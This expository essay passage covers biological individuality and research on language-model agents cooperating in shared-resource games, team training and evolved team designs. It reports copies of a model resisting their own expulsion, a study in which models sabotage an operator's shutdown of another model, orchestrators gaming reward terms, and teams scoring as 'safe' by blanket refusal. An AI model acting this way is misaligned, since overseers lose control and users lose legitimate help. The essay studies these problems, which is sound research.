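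Cells exchange chemical and electrical signals, and the tissue as a whole stops growing when a limb is complete, even though no single cell can detect whether the limb has the right number of fingers. Watson and Levin argue that development adjusts to circumstances in this way rather than following a fixed genetic script. That would explain why the same signalling still works when cells are in an arrangement none of their ancestors experienced.

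Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022) go further in *Design for an Individual* and claim that genetic similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for cells to act as one body. Some planarian flatworms reproduce by splitting in two, without a single-cell stage, so their cells accumulate genetic differences over many generations. Yet they develop normally and rarely get cancer. In other animals, disrupting the electrical signals between cells can start cancerous growth without any genetic change, and restoring the signals sometimes reverses it. Xenobots also provide some support, because many combine cells from several embryos.

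This challenges the biology of relatedness less than it seems to, because relatedness explains how cooperation evolves and why it lasts, not whether a mixed group can function for two weeks. Unlike the fungus cultures of Bastiaans and colleagues, xenobots do not go through a series of generations in which cheats could spread, so their success with mixed cells does not show that a mixed body would remain cooperative over many generations.

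### How links between parts could learn

Levin's account does not explain how such signalling could arise among parts that had never belonged to a whole. One answer to this paradox of individuality, *ecological scaffolding*, begins with outside conditions that happen to sort the parts into groups. For example, microbes growing around separate reed stems form groups that can compete to colonise empty stems. The cells may then evolve traits that keep the groups together, though they might instead evolve to disperse.

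Watson, Levin and Buckley propose a mechanism that does not require groups to compete. An artificial neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between its units, and they argue that evolution can adjust the relationships between organisms or cells in the same way. They therefore call the theory *evolutionary connectionism*.

A simple version has parts that can each be in one of two states, written s = +1 or s = −1. A link of strength w joins each pair. Positive links reward both parts for matching, and negative links reward both for differing. The payoff to part *i* is:

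uᵢ = the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all other parts *j*

The process then runs as follows:

1. Each part switches to whichever state pays it more, until no part can gain by switching. The result is usually a mediocre compromise, because the parts cannot satisfy every link at once.
2. A shock resets the states at random, and the parts settle again, often into a different compromise. This happens many times.
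3. Meanwhile, the links change slowly. Whenever the parts have settled, each link shifts a little in favour of the current states: Δwᵢⱼ = ηsᵢsⱼ, where η is a small number. If two parts match, their link moves towards rewarding a match. Neural network researchers call this Hebbian learning.
4. The links gradually build up a memory of past compromises, so the parts return to those more easily. They also begin to reach arrangements they have never tried. A link that has learned from two parts in state +1 favours matching in general, so it also favours both being in state −1.

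After enough resets, the parts tend to settle into the same arrangement every time. Its total payoff is usually well above average and sometimes higher than that of any arrangement they reached before the links began to change. Nothing in the process scores the system as a whole. In living things, natural selection could carry out step 3 if individuals inherit traits that affect how they interact with their neighbours, and if variants that fit the neighbours' current states leave more offspring.

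The shocks must be repeated, because links that changed after only one settling would fix the first compromise in place. The links must also change more slowly than the states.

Watson, Levin and Buckley illustrate the process with a simulation by Power in which competition between species represented the rules of a Sudoku puzzle. For example, two species that each represented a 6 in the same row competed strongly. At first the ecosystem settled into solutions that broke many rules. Selection on individuals then changed how the species interacted, and in many cases the ecosystem eventually solved puzzles that people find very hard.

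### Coordination without a dilemma

The result depends on the assumption that each link in the simple model gives its two parts equal payoffs. A part that switches to raise its own payoff therefore raises the combined payoff of the others by the same amount. The parts can obstruct one another, but none can defect by gaining at the whole's expense.

A social dilemma such as the public goods game lacks this symmetry, because a member who defects gains at the others' expense. If every part follows its own payoff, all of them defect, so step 1 leads to the worst total and later steps have no better outcome to learn from. Watson, Levin and Buckley say that the total is guaranteed to rise only when interactions are symmetric. They also mention models more relevant to defection, in which individuals inherit preferences about group size or about whom they interact with, and selection on individuals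 sometimes favours more cooperative groupings.

Watson, Levin and Buckley argue that better coordination creates a new individual only if it involves a division of labour in which the best choice for each part depends on what the others do. Suppose a pair of cells thrives only if one feeds and the other reproduces. The best job for each cell then depends on what its partner is doing, so selection cannot consistently favour either job. It can consistently favour the ability to do whichever job the partner is not doing, which even genetically identical cells can have.

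In computing, this pattern is called *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A neural network can compute it only if it has a layer of units between its inputs and output. Watson, Levin and Buckley infer that a new individual needs similar depth, with some parts settling first and then directing others, as in an embryo. They suggest that if such a network also controlled when the parts reproduced, later selection on the parts might not be able to undo it.

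This is still a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that no single model shows the whole process. Power's ecosystem never became a unit that reproduced. In another model, pairs of cells evolved to divide their labour, but the modellers assumed that both cells had the same genes. Models that evolved the necessary depth relied on selection of the whole system, which the theory is meant to do without. *Biological arrow of time* (Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues, 2024) develops a related conjecture that parts come to encode the large-scale patterns they belong to.

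### What the cells brought with them

Xenobots cannot fill this gap, because their cells already had molecules for sticking together, signals for coordinating and cilia for moving fluid. The heart cells that began to contract together came from a lineage of animals that would have died if their heart cells had not done the same. Selection on whole frogs and their ancestors shaped all this machinery. Watson and Levin grant that natural selection supplies the "genetic hardware", though they deny that it dictates what the cells will build.

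The cells are also very alike. Even those from different embryos, which are not clones, belong to one species and share the same basic mechanisms for living in a body. A xenobot is therefore a new arrangement of cells that selection had already made cooperative.

*Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* describes moving bodies grown from the windpipe cells of adult humans, so the effect does not depend on amphibian or embryonic cells. But human cells have also been shaped by a long history of selection on bodies. A species whose cells have always lived alone would provide a better test.

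Xenobots do show that cooperation can transfer to a new whole, whose parts can be well aligned from the start if they acquired the right dispositions elsewhere. Frog cells formed bodies that could reproduce by sweeping loose cells into piles, although frogs do not reproduce this way and selection never favoured bodies that did.

For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a tendency to respond to the state of the joint work, to change its role when others have already filled it, and to stop when further action would benefit only itself. Training or selection would have to instil this tendency in varied settings where the success of a whole counted, since an agent that had worked in only one team might have learned habits that work nowhere else. The simulated foragers of Takata and colleagues evolved alone, so they had no such history.

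Even an agent with a history that favored cooperation might not stay cooperative in a new system. A xenobot's cells cannot leave descendants in another xenobot, however they behave. But if an agent's owner keeps retraining or copying it based on its individual score, the new system can reward defection that the old one did not.

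## Copies of one language model sharing a common resource

Copies of one language model are even more alike than a xenobot's cells. They run on the same *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a text. The cells of a body cooperate in large part because they share a genome. To test whether identical weights also lead agents to cooperate, researchers have given copies of one model a shared resource that they can easily ruin.

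### Five copies and one lake

The best-known of these tests is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built to study how language models manage shared resources. One model plays all five agents. In the main version they fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons, and each of the 12 months runs as follows:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
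2. The agents catch their fish at the same time, and everyone sees what each one took.
3. The agents discuss the situation freely.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and the game ends. Two other versions use the same numerical rules, with shepherds sharing a pasture and factory owners sharing a river. An agent's reward is its own total catch, and the researchers worded the instructions to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. They judged each group by how long its resource lasted.

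The sustainable catch follows from the doubling. If the lake holds h tons and the agents take x tons in total, the stock recovers as long as:

2(h − x) ≥ h, or x ≤ h/2

A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, and an agent that takes 10 tons every month ends with 120. If all five take 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake and end with 20 each.

A single agent can still gain by taking a little more. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake and the fifth takes 11. This leaves 49 tons, which double to 98. To refill the lake, the group must cut its catch the next month from 50 tons to 48, and if everyone shares this cut equally, each agent loses 0.4 tons. Overall, the fifth agent gains 0.6 tons, while the other four lose 1.6 tons in total.

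An agent that holds back therefore loses 0.6, and the others gain 1.6. By Hamilton's rule, selection would favour restraint at any relatedness above 0.375, and clones have a relatedness of 1. But the rule describes which traits spread over generations, and GovSim doesn't copy or remove agents based on their catch. The copies will hold back only if their training or instructions happen to make them.

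### Which groups kept their fish

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested groups of copies of one language model in a game where they shared a common resource, running each model five times in each version of the game. Groups of GPT-4o, the most successful model, lasted all 12 months in 53% of runs, and most other models never did. Groups of the weakest models caught an average of 20 tons of fish per agent and survived one month, so they had emptied the lake at the first opportunity.

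The agents in each of these groups had identical weights, but that was not enough to prevent overfishing. Most of the failures do not look like defection, because an agent that helps empty the lake in the first month also loses its own future catch. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch outside the group game, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only 30% of the time. Differences in this skill accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. This correlation comes from a small set of models, but it suggests that many agents failed to foresee the collapse.

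Two changes to the game support this reading. The first added a line to each agent's memory stating that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a given amount. Piatti and colleagues based the line on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Adding it lengthened survival by four months on average. But the line also gave agents the sustainable amount, which many of them could not work out, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of moral reasoning from that of help with the arithmetic.

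The other change, preventing the agents from talking, raised overuse by roughly a fifth in the four models that had done best. When they could talk, the agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. They had no way to enforce it, and they made excuses or punished anyone in only about 1% of their messages, so policing can't have contributed much.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with three runs per model and added newer models. The table gives the share of runs that lasted 12 months:

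| Model | Piatti and colleagues, all three versions | Curvo and colleagues, fishery | Fishery with the "if everyone" line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 47% | – | – |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

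The two studies' figures differ partly because the fishery is the easiest of the three versions.

Curvo and colleagues also replaced the fishing story with one that had the same mathematics, in which the agents had to clear rubbish from a shared house before it became unliveable. Several models that had emptied the lake within two months, including GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models, kept the house habitable in every run. Some groups discussed taking turns, which no group had done at the lake. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from human writing to share chores. If so, these copies cooperated because the situation resembled one in which people cooperate.

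In the replication's mixed-model runs, a group of four copies of DeepSeek-V3 and one of GPT-4o-mini lasted all 12 months, because GPT-4o-mini overfished at first but cut back when the others objected. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini in the group, only one run in three lasted that long, and with three or more, none did. A mixed group could therefore do better than five copies of GPT-4o-mini, which all overfished at once because they were identical.

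Newer models still do not succeed reliably. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models in a harsher fishery, where an agent drops out for good if its catch and savings fall below seven tons in a round, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. With a full lake, groups of GPT-5.4 Mini reached the end without losing an agent in all five runs. GPT-5.4 Nano managed this in four runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Small 4 and two Qwen 3.5 models in three each.

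Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 never succeeded. The Haiku groups overfished in every round, and the fish stock collapsed after 2.6 rounds on average. The Mistral groups never overfished, but most of their members caught too little and starved. None of the eight models tested was among the most capable of 2026, so stronger ones may do better.

### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

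Copies of one language model have a reason to cooperate that other agents lack. If two agents have the same weights, instructions and information, they will probably make the same choice, so each can choose the action that would be best if both took it. An agent that optimizes only its own score could cooperate for this reason, provided it can identify the other agent as a copy.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested the effect of that knowledge in a 20-round public goods game. Each player received 10 points a round, and the pot of contributions grew by 60% before the players split it. With two players, each got back only 0.8 points for every point it contributed, so this was again a social dilemma.

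In the first experiment, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompt told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced itself. When the prompt also told both players to maximise their own payoff, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 each gave about three points more per round to a supposed copy than to "another AI agent". When it told both to put the common good first, GPT-4o gave 2.3 points less to a supposed copy and Sonnet 4 gave 0.4 less.

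These effects were fragile. In a second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the partner's name every round and stopped asking for reasons. The extra three points between selfish players shrank to about half a point for Sonnet 4 and almost nothing for GPT-4o. Long and Teplica say the effect carried over from the first experiment, but it changed direction for several pairs of instructions.

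A third experiment comes closest to the question about shared weights, because four copies of one model played every game under identical instructions. The researchers varied only whether the prompt mentioned that the players were copies. When it did, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if instructed to serve the common good. With selfish instructions, its contributions did not change, while Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more and Llama 4 contributed significantly less. GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly.

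Models that were told they were playing with copies of themselves therefore often cooperated more, but not always. Having the same weights did little by itself. Four copies of Llama 4 with neutral instructions gave almost nothing by the end of the game, whether or not the prompt said they were copies.

### Free-riding and fixed habits

Several studies found that *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, cooperate less than models without this training. Long and Teplica report that in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), seven models played a public goods game for 15 rounds. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models often kept their points while benefiting from the others' contributions, whereas models without reasoning training mostly cooperated.

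Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found a similar difference among small open models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect, but a lone defector gets five and its partner gets none. Ordinary models often kept cooperating with a partner that exploited them. Reasoning models tended to pursue the immediate payoff, which undermined cooperation that would have earned them more over time.

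A brief reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of the reasoning models more cooperative. They could already cooperate but had been planning only one round ahead, and longer reasoning about the wrong goal had made them less cooperative.

Models that do cooperate may be doing so out of habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied how much cooperation was worth. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a catastrophe wiped out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

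If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) units on average at risk p. This is 36 units at a risk of 10%, so the group does best by contributing nothing, but 4 units at 90%, so the group does better by meeting the target. The two options give the same average payoff at a risk of 50%.

Six copies of one model rarely adjusted their payments to the level of risk. Four of the five models paid about 20 units per player at every level of risk above zero. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when the risk was zero, although this helped nobody. When the researchers asked separately which option had the higher payoff, three of the models usually identified it correctly, but they still paid the same amount in the game.

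With a more neutrally worded prompt, adding the instruction that only the player's own final payoff mattered cut the average payment at zero risk from 18.0 units to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Both models still paid about 20 units at a risk of 10%. This could reflect extreme caution or a habit of paying an equal share whenever there is any reason to pay.

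Agents that all share a habit can look like well-aligned parts of a group if the habit suits the task. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite met the target in every game. Groups of Qwen3-235B met it in only 2% of games, because nearly all the copies paid steadily for nine rounds and then paid nothing in the last. Each of these copies saved two units but risked losing the rest of its savings in the catastrophe. They skipped the last payment just as often when it wasn't needed, so they seem to have been reacting to the round number rather than weighing a chance to cheat.

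A single copy of Qwen3-235B could make a mixed group fail. Five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and one of Qwen3-235B succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini copies contributed exactly what the target required and left no margin. Five copies of Qwen3-235B usually succeeded when grouped with one copy of Grok 4.20, which habitually contributed more than its share. When every member of a group is a copy of the same model, no member can make up for a fault they all share.

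### One set of weights, several aims

A cell's work helps pass on copies of its genome through the body's eggs or sperm. An agent's catch has no comparable effect on the weights it shares with the other agents. Those weights change only when a developer trains the model, and developers have usually trained language models by scoring one copy's output on a task. This rewards weights that make a copy succeed at its own work, but does not test how the copy treats others like it. Similarly, the foragers in the work of Takata and colleagues evolved alone before they encountered a crowd.

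An agent gets its job from whoever writes its instructions, whereas a cell gets its job from signals that selection on whole bodies has shaped. A manufacturer might use one copy of a model to buy parts while the supplier uses another copy to sell them. The two copies have identical weights but opposing interests, and each does its job by getting better terms at the other's expense. Even copies that work for one owner have different contexts (the instructions, messages and results each has in front of it), and they may have separate budgets or targets.

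Piatti and colleagues showed how much instructions matter by adding a newcomer to four agents that had fished together for three months. All five ran on GPT-4o, but the newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The share of runs in which the fish stock survived fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch almost halved. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to fish less.

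Rehm found a sharper conflict between copies by shrinking the lake until it could supply only 28 tons a round, enough to feed four agents at seven tons each but not five. The agents could write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote, and a law could expel a member. Before each vote, a test run showed what the law would do.

Across the full, tight and shrunken lakes, agents passed only 1.6% of the laws whose test run named someone for expulsion. Agents sometimes discovered that a general rule they had written would expel a particular member. In seven of the eight models, they voted for their own law less often if it would expel them. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own law 85% of the time when it would expel another agent and 3% of the time when it would expel its author. Every voter in a run had the same weights, so each copy was protecting its own place in the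 group, unlike a healthy cell, which does not resist a signal to die.

Only one of 40 groups on the shrunken lake reached the end without starvation. When Rehm switched on extended reasoning, 11 of 40 did, all by taking the painful step of reducing their membership. Reasoning therefore does not always make agents worse for the group.

The agents' willingness to leave also depended on the prompt, not only on the weights. In a separate test, Rehm showed agents the same law, which removed a member, with or without a short note in the prompt. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note telling them to follow their own interest.

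Identical weights offer one of the protections of a shared genome, since weights that produce greedier behavior cannot spread through a group that has only one set of weights. But a greedy strategy can still spread through the copies' instructions and memories if agents imitate whichever copy earns the most.

Agents that help one another may do so against their owner's wishes. Rehm, Potter and colleagues (2026) found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that models would sabotage an operator's attempt to shut down another model when doing so had no downside for them. Cooperation among an owner's agents is therefore not evidence that they are working for the owner.

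## Teams of language-model agents trained or selected as one system

Developers have mostly trained language models by scoring one copy at a time, which may help explain why copies cooperate so unreliably. They can instead score a whole team on its joint result and use that score to improve the team, which is the closest engineered counterpart to collective-level selection. Developers can train all the agents on a *shared reward*, a training signal based on the team's result and identical for every agent. They can also train only a coordinator and leave the agents under it fixed, or leave every model unchanged and search for better team designs. All three methods use the joint score, but only the search copies whole teams according to it.

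### Who earned the reward?

When a team is trained with a shared reward, it attempts the same problem several times. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average, then makes what the agents wrote in above-average attempts more likely and what they wrote in below-average attempts less likely. No agent can gain by making a teammate worse off, because they all receive the same reward, but the reward doesn't show how much each agent contributed to it.

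Suppose agent A finds a document, agent B works out the answer from it, and agent C posts an empty message. The answer is correct, so each agent receives the team's reward of 1. If the team succeeds half the time, this reward is 0.5 above average. Training therefore makes C's empty message more likely, along with A's search and B's reasoning.

The *difference reward* corrects this by subtracting the score that the team would have achieved without the agent:

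Dᵢ = G(whole team) − G(team without agent *i*)

| Agent | Shared reward | Team's score without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, finds the document | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, works out the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, adds nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

C now receives 0, so training no longer strengthens its empty message.

A shared reward does not favour idleness over useful work on average, because agent C's empty message becomes more likely when the team succeeds but less likely when it fails. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and the team succeeds in 50% of attempts when C is idle and 60% when C helps. If C is idle half the time, the average reward is 0.55. Idle attempts average 0.05 below that and helpful ones 0.05 above it, so training should eventually favour helping. But the reward for a single attempt is either 0.45 above the average or 0.55 below it, so C's effect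 is hard to detect among the successes and failures of its teammates. This problem usually grows with the size of the team.

Difference rewards have drawbacks too. Calculating them requires running the team without each agent in turn, or estimating the result, which takes a lot of compute with large models. They also give too little credit to redundant agents. If two agents can each find the answer alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive 0 even though the team needs one of them. Bodies rely on such redundancy, for example in their overlapping checks on cell division.

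The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, handles backups better by averaging what an agent adds over every order in which the team could assemble. Whichever of the two agents joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each averages one half. But the number of subteams doubles with each extra agent, from 8 for a team of three to 1,024 for a team of ten.

### A team of two that worked like one

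In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found an idle agent in ReMA, a system that trains two agents to solve mathematics problems. One agent plans the solution and monitors progress, while the other carries out the reasoning. The agents take turns and share the same weights but have different instructions. ReMA rewards only the final answer and applies that reward equally to every turn.

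The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and checking how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner became dominant. The reasoning agent often left its turn blank or just summarised what the planner had written.

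The reasoning agent gained nothing that the planner did not also gain, so this was not defection. The shared weights did not prevent the behavior. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the pair scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, a difference of only three problems. Telling the agents to avoid trivial responses raised the score to 75.6% but did not restore the reasoning agent's original influence.

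Zhang and colleagues blame agents' idleness more on a detail of the training formula than on the shared reward. The formula divides each attempt's effect by its number of turns so that long conversations do not dominate. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another in four, each turn of the shorter attempt gets twice as much reinforcement. Early in training, attempts with an idle agent tended to be shorter, so their turns got more reinforcement.

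The researchers claim that the division also favours short attempts when the team fails. But under their formula, a shorter failed attempt receives a larger penalty per turn, so failure favours longer attempts. The bias towards short attempts therefore depends on the team succeeding often enough.

Their remedy had three parts:

1. They stopped dividing by the number of turns.
2. They added credit for influence on the next message, averaged over similar messages from different attempts to make the estimate steadier.
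3. They let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. It earned credit if discarding that work made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, measured in billions of weights:

| Training | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Pair, ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
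| Single agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Pair, with the remedy | 58.4 | 62.5 |

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) cites ReMA as a significant improvement on reasoning tests. ReMA did outperform the untrained pair here, but a single trained agent did better than both. With the remedy, the trained pair outperformed the single agent, and the reasoning agent's influence now grew during training.

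Each part of the remedy seems to have helped. On four of the tests, the smaller model's scores fell when the researchers restored the division by turns, removed the influence credit or removed the option to restart. But some of these differences come from very few questions.

A misleading message can also strongly influence the next one. A difference reward would instead measure the message's effect on the final result. The remedy still rewards correct answers, which limits the risk of rewarding misleading messages, but an agent could in principle earn some credit just for influencing later messages.

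### Training only the coordinator

Developers can avoid much of this problem by training only one agent in the team. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this with its model, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). An *orchestrator* divides a task into pieces, creates *subagents* to work on them in parallel, and combines the results. The subagents run on a fixed earlier version of the model. Training changes only the orchestrator, which receives the subagents' output as information from its environment, just as it would receive a web page.

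Moonshot chose this arrangement because credit is hard to assign when the final answer alone doesn't show which subagents did well. Training everything together was also likely to be unstable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, identifies K2.5 as the only industrial system in its sample whose developer disclosed training the orchestrator this way, though not in enough detail to reproduce it.

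The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r(parallel) + λ₂ · r(finish) + r(performance)

The last term scores the team's result. With that term alone, the orchestrator could end up doing all the work itself, a failure that Moonshot calls serial collapse. The first term therefore rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. But an orchestrator can exploit that term by creating many subagents without dividing the task sensibly, so the middle term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the team's result.

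*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a similar collapse in another system. When reinforcement learning started from an untrained orchestrator, most of its early attempts to call other agents failed because of formatting errors, and it learned to answer without calling them. Its developers prevented this by first training it on examples of successful calls and of recovery from errors.

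Moonshot also limits *critical steps*, a measure of how long the team takes. Each stage's count is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 10 and 40, the stage counts as 41 critical steps. Dividing the same work evenly among the subagents reduces the count to 21. Adding a fourth subagent that does nothing leaves it at 21, so the measure neither rewards nor penalises idle subagents.

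On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the team scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for K2.5 working alone. But a single K2.5 that cleared its history when it grew too long scored 74.9%, so much of the team's advantage may come from giving each agent less to keep track of. Moonshot also lists this as a benefit of the design. On WideSearch, which tests the collection of many facts, the team scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. These comparisons do not show how much of the gain came from training the orchestrator, because an untrained one might also have benefited from subagents.

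Freezing the subagents' weights protects the team somewhat as a separate germ line protects an organism. Nothing a subagent does during a task can change the weights that later subagents use, so training cannot make subagents idle or selfish. Training also cannot make them better teammates, so the orchestrator can only learn to work around their faults.

Making one part responsible for coordination also carries a risk. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that an orchestrator with broad abilities and unrestricted access to information and tools recreates a single all-powerful agent at a higher level. The team's alignment would then depend mostly on that one agent's alignment.

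Some developers reverse the arrangement and train a subagent to serve a fixed main model. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes QAgent, in which a search agent receives a reward of 1 if the main model answers correctly using the documents the agent found. This reward can still assign credit wrongly, because a search agent that found nothing useful also receives 1 if the main model would have answered correctly anyway.

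### Breeding team designs

A team can also improve without any change to the models in it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes GPTSwarm as a network of agents in which an optimiser gradually changes the strength of the links. This resembles Watson's theory of learning through relationships, except that a performance signal guides the changes.

Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, came closer to breeding. Each of their designs is a computer program that sets out the agents' roles and instructions, the order in which they work and which messages they can read. The search runs as follows:

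1. It starts with seven designs written by people, including a debate between agents.
2. It scores each new design as a whole on a set of test questions.
3. It groups designs with similar code and picks the best in each group, so that one successful type does not crowd out the rest.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alters one of these designs or combines two, producing ten new designs per generation.
5. The new designs join the population, and the cycle repeats.

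When the search has two goals, such as task performance and safety, step 3 keeps each design in a group unless another design in that group does better on one goal and at least as well on the other.

This is collective-level selection in a fairly pure form. Designs vary, their descendants inherit many of their features, and the team's score determines which designs produce descendants. No agent can get itself copied more often by exploiting a teammate. Successful combinations of roles can also persist, unlike in the robot experiments, where researchers reshuffled the winning teams.

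Selecting whole teams does not guarantee that every part contributes to the answer. Rosser and Foerster publish the code of one evolved design, a panel of eight agents. Two never generate text. The program creates one but never uses it, and posts a fixed message in the name of the other, the moderator. Three subject experts revise their answers after a critic challenges them, but the program never passes these revisions to the agent that writes the joint answer. The search scored answers but not computing costs, so there was little selection pressure to remove the waste. Rosser and Foerster suggest adding cost as a goal in future work.

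### What happened to safety

Rosser and Foerster ran the search for 20 generations on each of three tests: DROP for reading comprehension, MMLU for general knowledge and GPQA for graduate-level science. They selected only for the task score in one set of runs, and in another they also selected for safe responses to harmful requests, many of them disguised to get past a model's refusals. Another model judged whether the responses were safe.

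| Designs | Safety, task score only | Safety, both goals |
|---|---|---|
| Starting designs | 17.8–55.6% | 18.0–40.8% |
| Evolved on DROP | 39.4% | 86.0% |
| Evolved on MMLU | 58.0% | 84.4% |
| Evolved on GPQA | 43.8% | 49.2% |

Selecting for task performance alone did not make the teams clearly safer or less safe, and Rosser and Foerster conclude that it creates no strong pressure in either direction. But these runs barely improved the task scores. On MMLU, the evolved design scored 82.4%, slightly below the best starting design in the comparison. Because selection was so weak, the results are little evidence of what stronger selection would do.

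*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a 20-round search for a better design for solving coding problems, using AFlow, another program that searches over team designs. The search began with one agent writing an answer and ended with a design that combined three independent attempts. The final design was less safe than the original on a test involving risky code, although it looked harmless. One possible reason is that three attempts give a model three chances to comply with a request it should refuse. This was one search with one model, so it does not show how common the problem is.

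Other evidence comes from single agents that modify themselves. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that one such agent, SEAgent, completed 39.5% of unsafe computer tasks before modifying itself and 55.3% afterward. *Harmony Harness* (2026) notes that safety tests usually examine agents that don't change, so they rarely show how self-improvement affects safety.

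Adding safety to the selection criteria had a much larger effect. Rosser and Foerster report an average safety improvement of 79.4% over the safest starting design. Safety roughly doubled on DROP and MMLU but rose by only about a fifth on GPQA. They also report that the teams kept or improved their abilities. This holds for MMLU and GPQA, but the design they chose for DROP scored 62.0% on that benchmark, below six of the seven starting designs.

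One design from the GPQA run scored 95.2% on safety, largely by refusing to answer. It scored 49.6% on a separate test of helpfulness, where the starting designs scored 85% to 87%. Rosser and Foerster excluded it, so their chosen design for GPQA has a much lower safety score. One of the changes they had suggested to Claude was a fail-safe that returns a default response when it detects harmful behaviour, and this suggestion may have made blanket refusal easy to discover.

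They also ran a search that rewarded both unsafe responses and performance on DROP. It produced a design that gave unsafe responses 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst starting design, a difference within the margin of error. The design from this search that performed best on DROP gave unsafe responses only 26.0% of the time, less often than any starting design, so task performance and safety did not simply trade off against each other.

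### Can training replace a long history?

Speed is a strong argument for using training as a substitute for evolution. Evolution required useful mutations to arise and whole organisms to live, reproduce and die. A training program can adjust an agent's weights directly towards a better joint result, and a language model can rewrite a team's design in minutes. Scoring the team as a whole also removes the advantage that a selfish agent would gain under individual-level selection.

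The objection is that this process aligns the parts only with the score, and only on the training tasks. Organisms succeed by leaving descendants, and they can't fake that. A team's score is usually a stand-in for what its owner wants, so the team can raise the score without providing it. For example, an orchestrator can earn a reward for parallel work by creating pointless subagents, and a team can look safe by refusing everything. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that as search methods improve, defining a good design becomes a bigger problem than finding one.

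The experiments also tested a narrow range of situations. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their pair on mathematics, and AgentBreeder tested each design on new questions from the benchmark used to select it. More importantly, neither study gave an agent an opportunity to gain at its team's expense, whereas the cells in bodies have had such opportunities in every generation. The studies show that joint scoring can improve coordination, but not that it produces agents that would keep cooperating when they could gain by defecting.

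Developers could include such temptations in training and score the team on how well it copes. They would also need to protect whatever polices the team. Natural selection preserves a body's controls on its cells, but selecting teams by score would not protect a safety reviewer that slows the work without raising the score. Lin and colleagues warn that if a design can rewrite itself, any safeguard inside it also becomes subject to optimisation.

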